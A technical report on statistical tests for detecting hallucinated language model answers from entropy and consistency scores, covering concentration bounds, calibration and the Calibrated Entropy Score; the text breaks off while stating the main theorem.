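# Statistical tests for detecting hallucinated language model outputs from sampled scores: guarantees and assumptions

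## The testing problem: sampled answers, scores and two kinds of error

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, so its answers to the same factual question can differ. Some will be fluent but false, and these are usually called hallucinations. Checking every answer against a database is slow and works only for facts in the database. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the model's own output: how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens, the confidence score the model gives when prompted for one, and whether further answers to the same question agree with the first.

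Each of these signs can be expressed as a score, but a score alone does not set the threshold for calling an answer a hallucination. Statistical testing supplies a rule for setting it and a theorem that limits how often the rule errs. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, build such a rule, the Calibrated Entropy Score, from the token distributions of a single answer. Nie, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *FactTest*, set a threshold on a correctness score to limit how often hallucinations go undetected. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine several scores using conformal p-values, which rank a new score among older ones. The theorems in these papers differ in what they count and which errors they limit, though they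 sometimes use the same name for different errors.

### The judge behind the label

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a response outside the set of all factually correct responses to the prompt. That set is not available when the model answers, so the testing frameworks use a judge instead. Villani and colleagues define the judge as a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The judge can be a human expert or another language model, and they used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, in their experiments. Nie and colleagues compare the output with a reference answer.

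Li and colleagues also start from a reference answer, but they label prompts. They sample 20 answers to each prompt and measure each answer's word overlap with the reference using the standard ROUGE-L score. An answer passes if its score exceeds 0.3. A prompt counts as correct if at least 18 of its 20 answers pass, and as hallucinating otherwise.

From here on, an output is hallucinated if the chosen judge labels it factually wrong, and correct otherwise. Any guarantee is then about that judge's labels, and the choice of judge can matter a great deal. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found in a human study that a language model's labels were closer to people's than ROUGE's were, and re-examined existing detectors with the language model as judge instead. This change of labels alone lowered the standard accuracy figure by as much as 45.9% for a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how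 improbable the output's tokens were under the model that generated them.

Human labels are not fully reliable either. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had two annotators label 201 machine-written sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.748 for accurate versus inaccurate, and 0.595 when annotators also had to separate minor from major inaccuracy. Where the two disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label. A test can allow for a judge's mistakes if their frequency is known. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's true and false positive rates from a set of outputs with ground-truth labels and uses those rates in its test, so it still requires true labels for some outputs.

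### How the scores work

Token entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread over possible next tokens at one step. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy is −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, when two tokens share it equally. The maximum is ln d for a vocabulary of d tokens, or ln k if one uses only the k most likely. Manakul and colleagues illustrate the link between entropy and factual accuracy with two sentence openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about football puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and the one the model generates is likely to be wrong. They summarised a sentence by the average and the maximum of its token entropies, and the Calibrated Entropy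 Score still uses those two summaries.

Token entropy also rises when the model spreads probability across different wordings of the same answer. Some providers do not release the token probabilities needed to compute it.

Stated confidence can be computed from the model's text output alone. A follow-up prompt includes the question and the model's answer, and the model rates how likely the answer is to be right. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe a 2023 version in which the model must choose between "incorrect", "uncertain" and "correct", which are scored 0, 0.5 and 1. P(True), which goes back to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, also uses a prompt that includes the answer, but its score is the probability that the answer is true. In the original version this is the probability of the token "True", so computing it requires token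 probabilities. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and are high when the answer looks sound. Subtracting them from 1 gives scores that are high when the answer looks suspicious. Readers need to check which direction a score runs, because Bouchard and Chauhan orient all their scores towards confidence and Liu and colleagues flag an output when its score is low.

SelfCheckGPT, the 2023 method of Manakul and colleagues, compares each sentence of the answer with further samples from the same prompt. One variant uses a language-inference model, which classifies whether one text implies another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. This variant ignores the neutral class and computes a contradiction score, exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)), where z_e and z_c are the model's raw outputs for entailment and contradiction. The entailment score is 1 minus the contradiction score. Each sentence's final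 score is its average contradiction score over all the samples, which lies between 0 and 1.

Later papers have changed how this score is calculated. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, keeps the neutral class in the calculation, averages over samples, and then uses the worst sentence's score for the whole answer. Bouchard and Chauhan run the classifier in both directions and average the two results. Two papers may therefore report different entailment-based consistency scores for the same answers. Another of the original variants, based on word-sequence frequencies, has no upper limit, so theorems that assume bounded scores do not apply to it.

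Semantic entropy (Kuhn et al., 2023; Farquhar et al., 2024) deals with the wording problem. It groups sampled answers that entail each other into clusters and takes the entropy over clusters, −Σ P(C) ln P(C). In the discrete version, P(C) is the share of answers in cluster C. With one main answer and m further ones, the result lies between 0 (all agree) and ln(m+1) (no two agree), and Bouchard and Chauhan divide by that maximum to get a 0–1 scale. They note that the version that weights clusters by token probability has no such maximum.

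### One question, ten further answers

Suppose a user asks what year the Suez Canal opened. The right answer is 1869; digging began in 1859. The model's main answer is "The Suez Canal opened in 1859." The system samples ten more answers from the model and scores how strongly each one implies the main answer. The scores in this example are invented.

| Further answer | How many | Entailment scores against the main answer |
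|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1859 | 4 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.95 |
| It opened in 1869 | 5 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 |
| It opened in the mid-nineteenth century | 1 | 0.50 |

The scores add up to 4.50, so the average is 0.45 and the suspicion score is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. With a threshold of 0.40, the system correctly flags the answer. The vague reply scores 0.50 because it neither implies nor contradicts the main answer, and the scoring has no neutral class for such replies.

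If the main answer were 1869 and the ten samples stayed the same, five would agree with it and four would contradict it. The suspicion score would be about 0.45, and the system would flag a correct answer. If the main answer were still 1859 and all ten samples repeated it, the score would drop to about 0.03 and the system would accept the false date. Agreement between samples is evidence of how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can give a wrong answer consistently.

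Semantic entropy treats the original eleven answers as one batch. They form clusters of five, five and one, which gives an entropy of 0.93 nats out of a possible 2.40. The score is the same whichever answer the user saw, so it is more a score for the question than for any single answer.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and error rates

Where should the 0.40 come from? A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data would be too unusual if it were true, and an alternative that takes over when it falls. Let the null be "this output is correct" and the alternative "this output is hallucinated". Write F0 for the cumulative distribution function of the score among correct outputs (F0(t) is the share that score t or less) and F1 for the same function among hallucinated ones. If the rule flags every score above a threshold t, then:

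- the false alarm rate, the probability of flagging a correct output, is 1 − F0(t);
- the detection power, the probability of flagging a hallucinated output, is 1 − F1(t).

Raising t never increases either of them. The classical solution, named after Neyman and Pearson and described for language model outputs in *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025), treats the two errors unequally. The user sets a maximum probability α of rejecting a true null (a Type I error) and, among the tests that stay within this limit, prefers the one that least often fails to reject a false null (a Type II error).

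The p-value puts a score on a common scale: it is the probability, if the null is true, of a score at least as high as the one observed. If 3% of correct outputs score 0.55 or more, the Suez answer has a p-value of 0.03, and a rule that flags p-values of 0.05 or less raises false alarms on at most 5% of correct outputs. In practice nobody knows F0, so the frameworks use a calibration set of past outputs that the judge has already labelled, either to estimate F0 or to avoid needing it.

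The probability that an answer is correct depends on how common hallucinations are, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the answer has a 3% chance of being correct. Across the 80 combinations of model and dataset that Villani and colleagues ran, the median hallucination rate was 27%, with a range from 4% to 78%. A test with a false alarm rate of 10% and a detection power of 60%, applied to 1,000 outputs at the median rate, would leave 108 of the 270 hallucinated outputs and 657 of the 730 correct ones unflagged, so about 14% of the unflagged outputs would be hallucinated. At the 78% rate, with the same false alarm rate and power, 312 of the 510 unflagged outputs would be hallucinated, or 61%.

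### Which mistake is the Type I error?

The null hypothesis can be either that the model is right or that it is wrong. Villani and colleagues take as their null that the token entropies are consistent with those of correct outputs, and Li and colleagues take as theirs that the prompt is unlikely to produce hallucinations. In both tests, a Type I error is a needless flag. Nie and colleagues instead take as their null that the model does not answer the question correctly, so the system must gather evidence before it releases an answer, and a Type I error is a hallucination passed as truthful. They chose this null because in high-stakes uses such as diagnosis, a wrong answer that looks reliable does more damage than a refusal.

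A guarantee to keep Type I errors under 5% can therefore limit opposite errors in different papers. This report uses "false alarm" for flagging a correct output and "accepted hallucination" for failing to flag a hallucinated one.

Limiting one error rate guarantees very little about the other. A detector that never flags anything has a false alarm rate of zero but accepts every hallucination. Flagging everything prevents this but leaves users with no answers. For a medical or legal system, a limit on accepted hallucinations seems more valuable than a limit on false alarms, though it would still be important to know how many good answers the detector rejects to meet it.

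### Why a high AUROC guarantees nothing

Most papers on hallucination detection report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection power against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random hallucinated output scores higher than a random correct one, with 0.5 as chance level. AUROC is convenient for comparing scores because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. For the same reason, it doesn't bound any error rate, since error rates are defined only for a chosen threshold.

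A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the threshold one cares about. If 10% of correct outputs score above every hallucinated output and the other 90% score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below 10% catches no hallucinations.

Real scores show a milder form of this. Li and colleagues tested lexical similarity, a score based on the word overlap among sampled answers, on TriviaQA questions with the model Llama-2-13B. Its AUROC was 86.7%, but at a 10% false alarm rate it detected only 29.6% of the prompts on which the model hallucinated. Semantic entropy, with the same model on the CoQA dataset, had a slightly lower AUROC of 85.1% but detected 56.7%. These detection rates are best-case figures for the single scores, because the researchers chose each threshold using the test labels. In deployment, the threshold has to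 be set before the detector is used on new cases.

### Tokens, answers and prompts

Statistical guarantees improve with the number of observations. In this field, an "observation" can be a token within one answer, one of several answers to the same prompt, or a prompt in a calibration set. Having many observations of one kind does not make up for having few of another.

Villani and colleagues treat an answer's tokens as the sample. They assume that, given the length of a correct answer, its token entropies are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, their error bounds shrink as the answer gets longer. They also need labelled answers to estimate the distribution. The assumption is strong because each token depends on the text before it, and they concede that it does not strictly hold.

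SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both use repeated answers to one prompt. If the system draws each answer afresh with the same settings, the answers are i.i.d. for that prompt. Drawing a hundred further answers about the Suez Canal instead of ten would give a much more precise estimate of the average agreement, but it would not show how the score behaves on other questions.

That requires many prompts. Nie and colleagues assume i.i.d. question–answer pairs and set their threshold on the pairs that the model got wrong. Li and colleagues use calibration prompts that the judge labelled correct, 1,000 by default. With 20 samples per prompt, that makes 20,000 answers, but these are used to compute the scores and labels, so the size of the calibration set in the theorem is 1,000.

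| Framework | Null hypothesis | Type I error | What the guarantee counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villani and colleagues | Entropies match those of correct outputs | False alarm | Tokens in the new answer; labelled answers for the reference distribution |
| Nie and colleagues | The model does not answer correctly | Accepted hallucination | Question–answer pairs judged wrong |
| Li and colleagues | The prompt is unlikely to produce hallucinations | False alarm | Calibration prompts judged correct |

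Basic conformal p-values require the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is a weaker condition than i.i.d. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, even though the draws are not independent, since each card dealt changes what remains. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the score of a new correct output equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, and the p-value is computed from that rank. Hu, Zhang and colleagues observe in *CoFact* that real-world use often violates exchangeability because the inputs change over time. If an operator calibrates on trivia and users then ask about drug doses, the rank of a new score no longer has a known distribution.

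## What bounded scores guarantee about a sample mean and a sample maximum

The suspicion score for the Suez Canal answer was an average over ten further answers, and ten new ones would have given a somewhat different number. To judge whether 0.55 is high, we need to know how far an average of ten can be from the value it would approach with unlimited sampling. If the scores lie in a known interval and the draws are i.i.d., a classical inequality limits this error for every distribution. The largest score in a sample also follows a simple law, but knowing the interval helps much less with the maximum than with the mean. All of these results require independent draws, and real scores are not always independent.

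### How far an average can stray

Let X₁, …, X_m be i.i.d. scores in an interval of width R, with mean μ and sample average X̄. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is

P(X̄ − μ ≥ Δ) ≤ exp(−2mΔ²/R²),

and the same bound holds for an average that falls Δ or more below μ.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves the inequality as follows. For any λ > 0, the average exceeds μ by at least Δ exactly when exp(λΣ(Xᵢ − μ)) is at least exp(λmΔ). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of exp(λΣ(Xᵢ − μ)) divided by exp(λmΔ). Because the scores are independent, that expected value is the product of the expected values of the m terms exp(λ(Xᵢ − μ)), and because the scores are bounded, each of these is at most exp(λ²R²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(mλ²R²/8 − λmΔ). This bound is smallest at λ = 4Δ/R², and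 substituting that value gives the inequality. Without independence the factorisation fails, and the inequality can fail too. For example, if all m scores are copies of one fair coin toss, their average is always 0 or 1, however large m is.

Setting the bound equal to α and solving for m gives the required sample size:

m ≥ R² ln(1/α) / (2Δ²).

Suppose correct outputs share a mean score μ₀ and the system flags an answer when its average score reaches μ₀ + 0.2. For scores between 0 and 1 and a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the formula gives 2.996/0.08 = 37.4, so 38 samples. With 10 samples the bound on the false alarm rate is exp(−0.8) = 0.45, and with 20 it is exp(−1.6) = 0.20. Many detectors draw five or ten samples per question, for which the inequality gives only a weak bound at a gap of 0.2.

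The 38 samples limit only false alarms. If hallucinated outputs have a mean of exactly μ₀ + 0.2, their averages fall on both sides of the threshold, and the detector may miss about half of them. Moving the threshold to the midpoint between the two means leaves a gap of 0.1 on each side. Keeping both error rates under 5% then takes 150 samples, about four times as many, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap.

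For the Suez answer, the same inequality gives a 95% lower confidence limit on the long-run average. With ten samples, the limit is 0.55 − √(ln 20/20) ≈ 0.16. Ten samples therefore don't establish that the long-run average is above the threshold of 0.40, even though the observed average is.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds even for the worst-case distribution. If each score were a fair coin toss, the average would exceed its mean by 0.2 or more in 17% of samples of ten and 6% of samples of twenty, while Hoeffding's bounds are 45% and 20%. A detector with ten samples may well perform better than its bound, but proving this requires knowing more about the distribution. Chebyshev's older inequality, which uses only the variance, is weaker and would require 125 samples where Hoeffding's requires 38.

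The width R affects the number of observations needed as much as the gap does, because both are squared. Token entropy over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens ranges from 0 to 10.4 nats, so detecting a rise of 0.2 nats in the average takes about 108 times as many observations as detecting a rise of 0.2 on a 0–1 scale. That is roughly 4,030 tokens, which is a long answer.

When an auditor scores a random subset of a fixed archive without repeats, the draws are dependent because each one removes an item from the pool. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* shows that Hoeffding's bound still holds for the archive's average. Intuitively, if the first draws score above that average, the remaining items average below it, so later draws tend to pull the sample mean back.

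### When a small variance helps

Scores that cluster tightly have averages that cluster even more tightly, and Hoeffding's inequality takes no account of this. Bernstein's inequality does. For i.i.d. scores between 0 and 1 with variance ν, the average exceeds the mean by more than

√(2ν ln(1/α)/m) + ln(1/α)/(3m)

with probability at most α. The variance of such a score is never above 0.25. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, point out that for large samples this margin is about 2√ν times Hoeffding's, so the gain is large when ν is small and vanishes as ν approaches 0.25.

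The trouble is that nobody knows ν. Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance V and prove that the margin

√(2V ln(2/α)/m) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(m − 1))

is enough to cover the uncertainty in V as well. This is the empirical Bernstein bound. Its second term is expensive in small samples: with ten draws and α = 0.05 it is 0.96, almost the whole interval.

The table gives the number of draws each bound requires at α = 0.05. The last column assumes that the sample variance equals the true variance.

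| Gap Δ | Variance | Hoeffding | Bernstein, variance known | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 38 | 47 | 117 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 38 | 16 | 69 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 38 | 9 | 54 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 600 | 639 | 1,055 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 600 | 158 | 423 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 600 | 57 | 261 |

For a gap of 0.2, Bernstein's inequality needs fewer draws than Hoeffding's once the variance is below about 0.19. The empirical version never does, because it needs 45 draws even if all the observed scores are identical. It becomes worthwhile when the gap is small and the sample runs to hundreds, which fits a calibration set much better than a handful of answers to one question.

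Consistency scores also tend to have a large variance in the cases that are hard to decide. The ten Suez scores, nearly all close to 0 or 1, have a sample variance of 0.217. When every sample agrees with the main answer, the variance is tiny, but the average is then far below any sensible threshold, so a sharper bound would add little.

### From one average to a whole distribution function

A detector's false alarm rate at threshold t is 1 − F₀(t), where F₀(t) is the mean of an indicator that equals 1 if the score is at most t and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to it with R = 1, even for scores that have no upper limit. However, t must be chosen in advance, and in practice people choose it by looking at the calibration scores.

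The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every threshold at once. If F̂ is the empirical distribution function of n i.i.d. scores, so that F̂(t) is the share of them at or below t, then

P(sup over t of |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is the same as the two-sided Hoeffding bound for a single threshold, so the inequality covers all thresholds at once without a looser bound. According to *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024), Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a version in 1956, Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured the best constant in 1958, and Massart established it in 1990. Massart's one-sided version, with exp(−2nε²) on the right, had a restriction that mattered only for failure probabilities above one half, and Reeve removed it.

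Solving for ε gives a band that extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) on either side of F̂ and contains the whole of F with probability at least 1 − δ, as *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) describes. With 1,000 calibration scores and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.043. If 5% of the calibration scores lie above t, the actual false alarm rate at t could be between 0.7% and 9.3%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% can use the one-sided version, which has a margin of 0.039, and choose a threshold that at most 11 of the 1,000 scores exceed. To estimate every false alarm rate to within one percentage point, the operator would need 18,445 labelled correct outputs. Villani and colleagues extend the inequality to answers of random length for their reference distribution.

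The band is equally wide everywhere, so it is least useful in the tails, which matter most for a detector that uses the largest score. An error of 0.04 is tolerable for a probability of 0.5, but it is 40 times as large as a probability of 0.001. Reeve also proves a local version that narrows where F is close to 0 or 1, much as Bernstein's inequality narrows when the variance is small.

### The largest of m scores

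The maximum M of m i.i.d. scores is at most z exactly when every one of them is at most z. Each has probability F(z) of that, and the draws are independent, so

P(M ≤ z) = F(z)^m.

No bound or approximation enters, and the scores need not lie in an interval.

Suppose that correct outputs never score above some value z and that each draw from a hallucinated output exceeds z with probability 0.001. A detector that flags an output if any of its m draws scores above z then raises no false alarms and catches a hallucinated output with probability 1 − 0.999^m. This probability is about 1% for 10 draws, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. A 95% chance requires 0.999^m ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 20/0.0010005, which is 2,995 draws. In general, a 95% chance of seeing an event with small probability p requires about 3/p draws.

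The probability of a miss falls exponentially in m, as it does for a test on the mean, but the rate is −ln F₁(z), which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

If correct outputs sometimes exceed z as well, the false alarm rate is 1 − F₀(z)^m. Keeping it at 5% with 100 draws requires F₀(z) = 0.9995, so the operator must find a score that only one correct draw in 2,000 exceeds. A small error in F₀ can greatly increase the false alarm rate. If the true F₀(z) is 0.995, the rate is 39%, even though the error is less than half a percentage point and well within the DKW band for 1,000 calibration scores.

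### Estimating a mean and estimating an endpoint

Setting z at the right endpoint of F₀, the smallest value that correct outputs exceed with probability zero, would avoid false alarms altogether. The largest calibration score seems a natural estimate, since it never exceeds the endpoint and converges to it as the calibration set grows. But boundedness alone cannot guarantee how close this or any other estimator is to the endpoint at a given sample size.

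No fixed sample size is enough to estimate the right endpoint of every bounded distribution to within 0.1 at least 95% of the time. To prove this, let F be uniform between 0 and 0.8, and let G be the same distribution except that, with probability η, the score is 1 instead. The right endpoints are 0.8 and 1. If η is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 from G contains no score of 1 with probability 0.999, and in that case it has the same distribution as a sample from F. An estimator that is within 0.1 of F's endpoint at least 95% of the time must return less than 0.9 at least that often on samples from F. It therefore returns less than 0.9 at least 94.9% of the time on samples from G, which is more than 0.1 below G's endpoint. A much larger sample would probably contain a score of 1, but the same argument then applies with a smaller η.

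The means of the two distributions are 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6η, which differ by less than a millionth, so mistaking one distribution for the other causes a negligible error in the estimated mean. In general, moving probability mass η within an interval of width R changes the mean by at most ηR, but it can move the endpoint across the whole interval. Boundedness therefore guarantees a known rate for estimating the mean, but no rate for estimating the endpoint.

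Estimating a tail probability instead of the endpoint solves only part of the problem. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can learn the tail probability of an arbitrary continuous distribution to within a small relative error. The proof starts from an exponential distribution and shifts mass between neighbouring blocks, which changes the tail in a way that can't be detected from samples. The DKW inequality shows that a small absolute error is still possible, but distinguishing a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0001 this way takes a very large sample.

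The endpoint can be estimated under assumptions about the shape of the tail. *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements* (2018) assumes that the distribution function behaves like a power of the distance from the endpoint. As a simpler example, suppose there is no measurement noise and the probability of landing within a distance s of the endpoint is known to be at least s, for small s. Then the maximum of n draws falls short of the endpoint by more than s with probability at most (1 − s)^n, so 59 draws are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. This assumption excludes G, which puts far too little mass near 1.

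A weaker assumption may not exclude a distribution like G. *Distributed Inference for Tail Risk* (2021) estimates the endpoint when the tail has one of the limiting shapes of extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Its result holds as the sample grows without limit. If G spread its extra mass η evenly between 0.8 and 1 instead of placing it all at 1, it would satisfy this tail condition, but 1,000 draws would still give no information about the extra mass.

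Without such assumptions, an operator can still bound the share of future correct scores that will exceed the largest calibration score. With 1,000 correct scores, that share is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence, but how far above the largest score they will land remains unknown. A guarantee with a threshold beyond the right endpoint of F₀ therefore relies on knowledge that calibration data cannot supply, unless the threshold is at the upper end of the score range, where nothing would ever be flagged.

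### A ceiling on every test

Some failures are due to the choice of test, and others would defeat any test. The total variation distance separates the two. For two probability distributions P₀ and P₁ it is the largest difference |P₁(A) − P₀(A)| over all events A. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the whole sample of m scores for correct and for hallucinated outputs. Any detector that uses only these scores flags some set of samples A. Its power is P₁(A) and its false alarm rate is P₀(A), so by definition

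power − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance between P₀ and P₁.

The ceiling applies both to a neural network trained on the scores and to a test on their average. Only better scores or more draws can raise it. If the two distributions of a single draw are at total variation distance v, the distributions of m i.i.d. draws are at distance at most 1 − (1 − v)^m, which is never more than mv.

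In the earlier example, suppose that hallucinated draws follow the same distribution as correct ones, except for the one draw in a thousand that lands above z. The distance between the two distributions is 0.001 for a single draw and 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.01, for ten. A detector with a false alarm rate of 5% therefore has a power of at most 6%, whatever it computes from the ten scores. A test that flags any score above z has a false alarm rate of zero and a power of 1 − 0.999^m for m draws, which is the highest power possible at that false alarm rate. The maximum is the best possible statistic here, but with ten draws this test detects only about 1% of hallucinations.

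For scores between 0 and 1, the difference between two means is at most the total variation distance for a single draw. A difference in means of 0.2 therefore guarantees a distance of at least 0.2, which the tests based on Hoeffding's inequality can use. A difference in right endpoints guarantees only that the distance is above zero. For example, F and G have right endpoints 0.2 apart but a distance of one millionth.

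When the two distributions are the same, the ceiling is zero and every detector flags hallucinated and correct outputs at the same rate. Villani and colleagues acknowledge this limit for token entropies and give the example of a model trained on incorrect data.

### Rare signals

A hallucinated answer may have only a few unusual scores. Statisticians study this problem as sparse mixture detection. In *Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, Ligo, Moustakides and Veeravalli (2015) test the null hypothesis that every draw is noise against the alternative that each draw comes from a second distribution with probability ε and is otherwise noise.

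If each of m draws comes from the second distribution with probability ε, then with probability (1 − ε)^m none of them do, and the sample has the same distribution as one from the null. Any test therefore misses with probability at least (1 − ε)^m times one minus its false alarm rate. If one sampled answer in ten would reveal a hallucination, a detector with ten samples and a 5% false alarm rate misses at least 33% of hallucinations, however obvious the revealing answer is. With twenty samples, the minimum falls to 12%.

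The maximum's performance depends on how rare and how large the unusual scores are. Ligo and colleagues study Gaussian noise where unusual draws are shifted upwards. They compare the maximum with the likelihood ratio test, which has the smallest average error of any test when the two hypotheses are equally likely. That test requires knowing both distributions and ε. The table evaluates their boundaries for 10,000 draws, with shifts measured in standard deviations of the noise. The boundaries hold in the limit as the sample size grows, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

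| Unusual draws among 10,000 | Smallest shift any test can detect | Smallest shift the maximum can detect |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| about 40 | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| about 6 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

When a thousand scores are slightly raised, the maximum performs badly because the largest of the 9,000 noise values masks them all. The average does much better. It moves by ε times the shift and has a standard deviation of 1/√m, and comparing the two gives the same detection boundary as the best test. When only six scores are unusual, the average hardly moves, but the maximum detects them whenever detection is possible. However, it achieves the lowest possible miss rate only when the shift exceeds √(2 ln m), about 4.3 standard deviations for 10,000 draws.

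The maximum is simple, but it also produces false alarms. At the threshold √(2 ln m) that Ligo and colleagues analyse, the false alarm rate is about 11% for 100 draws and still about 7% for a million. An operator who knows the noise distribution can use F₀(z)^m to choose a higher threshold, but this leads to more misses.

Hallucination scores need not resemble Gaussian noise, which has a thin tail and no upper limit. Contradiction scores between 0 and 1 often cluster near 1, because any sample that disagrees with the main answer scores close to 1. In the Suez example, some samples disagreed with the main answer whether it was 1859 or 1869, so the largest score was close to 1 in both cases and did not distinguish the two answers. The averages were 0.55 and about 0.45, but by Hoeffding's formula, keeping both error rates under 5% with a gap of 0.1 would take about 600 samples.

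## The Calibrated Entropy Score: a test on the mean and maximum of token entropies

The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which Villani and colleagues published in May 2026, combines the average and the maximum, the two statistics from the previous section. It needs only one answer and computes both statistics from that answer's token entropies, so m in the theorems below is the number of tokens in the answer. In the paper's experiments, the median answer length was only 4 to 15 tokens, depending on the dataset.

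### Computing the score

The operator first runs the model on a set of prompts, records the entropy at every token and has the judge label each output. The operator then pools the tokens of all the correct outputs. The reference distribution F̂₀(x) is the share of pooled tokens with an entropy of x or less, so long answers contribute more to it than short ones.

To score a new answer, the detector takes the average h̄ and the maximum h_max of its token entropies, looks up both in the reference distribution and computes their geometric mean:

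CES = √(F̂₀(h̄) · F̂₀(h_max)).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the answer if it exceeds a threshold c.

As an invented example, suppose a model outputs the false sentence "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" as eight tokens, with entropies of 0.1, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 1.6 (the year) and 0.1 nats. The mean is 0.3 and the maximum is 1.6. If 70% of the pooled tokens have an entropy of at most 0.3 and 97% have one of at most 1.6, the score is √(0.70 × 0.97) = 0.82. Now suppose the model had put more probability on 1859, lowering the entropy there to 0.4 and the mean to 0.15. If 58% of the pooled tokens have an entropy of at most 0.15 and 76% have one of at most 0.4, the score falls to 0.66. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore flag the sentence in the first case but not in the second.

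*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) used both statistics before CES did. Its detector computes the entropy at each step from only the most likely tokens, averages it over the answer, and adds the largest contribution that each probability rank makes at any step. It learns the weights of these terms from labelled outputs, whereas CES has none to learn.

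Villani and colleagues also define an unsupervised version that skips the judge and pools the tokens of all outputs, correct or not.

### How many correct outputs the reference distribution needs

The theory assumes that the token entropies of all correct outputs are i.i.d. draws from one distribution F₀, whatever the length of the output. For the open-weight models, Villani and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. A given prompt therefore always produces the same entropies, and the only randomness comes from the choice of prompt. Under the independence assumption, a high entropy early in an answer doesn't help predict later entropies, even though it might be a sign of a hard question.

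The ordinary DKW inequality requires a fixed number of observations, but the number of pooled tokens depends on how long the answers happen to be. Villani and colleagues therefore prove a random-length version. For L independent correct outputs with random length T,

P(sup over x of |F̂₀(x) − F₀(x)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 (E[exp(−2Tε²)])^L ≤ 2 exp(−2Lε²).

The proof first fixes the lengths at m₁, …, m_L. The pool then holds N = m₁ + … + m_L i.i.d. tokens, and the ordinary inequality gives the bound 2 exp(−2Nε²). This bound factors into one term per answer, so averaging over the independent lengths gives the middle term. The last term follows because every answer has at least one token.

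Setting the last term equal to δ gives a sufficient number of correct outputs, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 738, however long the outputs are. If every output has ten tokens, the middle term reduces this number to 74.

An error of 0.05 in the reference distribution can become a larger error in the score. Each of the two factors may be off by ε, so their product may be off by 2ε, and taking the square root gives a bound of √(2ε), or 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. To reduce this bound to 0.05, the operator would need about 1.2 million pooled tokens. The worst case concerns answers with unusually low entropy. The detector would normally let these pass, because they get low scores and it flags only high ones. This conflicts with the reasoning of Villani and colleagues, who consider the worst case harmless because they expect CES to identify such answers correctly as atypical whatever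 the calibration error. For other answers, they prove a tighter bound, which limits the error to about 0.11 if both factors are at least 0.5.

For false alarms, a short argument that is not in the paper avoids the square root. Since F̂₀(h_max) is at most 1, an estimated score above c requires F̂₀(h̄) > c², and hence F₀(h̄) > c² − ε if the estimate is within ε of the true value. With c = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, the estimation error has no more effect than lowering the threshold to 0.87. Subtracting the general error bound from the threshold would lower it to 0.58.

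### The theorem on error rates

The paper's main result, Theorem 5, treats F₀ as known. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the mean token entropies of correct and hallucinated outputs, and let ζ₀ and ζ₁ be the right endpoints of F₀ and F₁. The operator picks two values μ and ζ and sets the threshold at c = √(F₀(μ)F₀(ζ)). For an answer of m i.i.d. tokens and a vocabulary of size d, the theorem has three parts:

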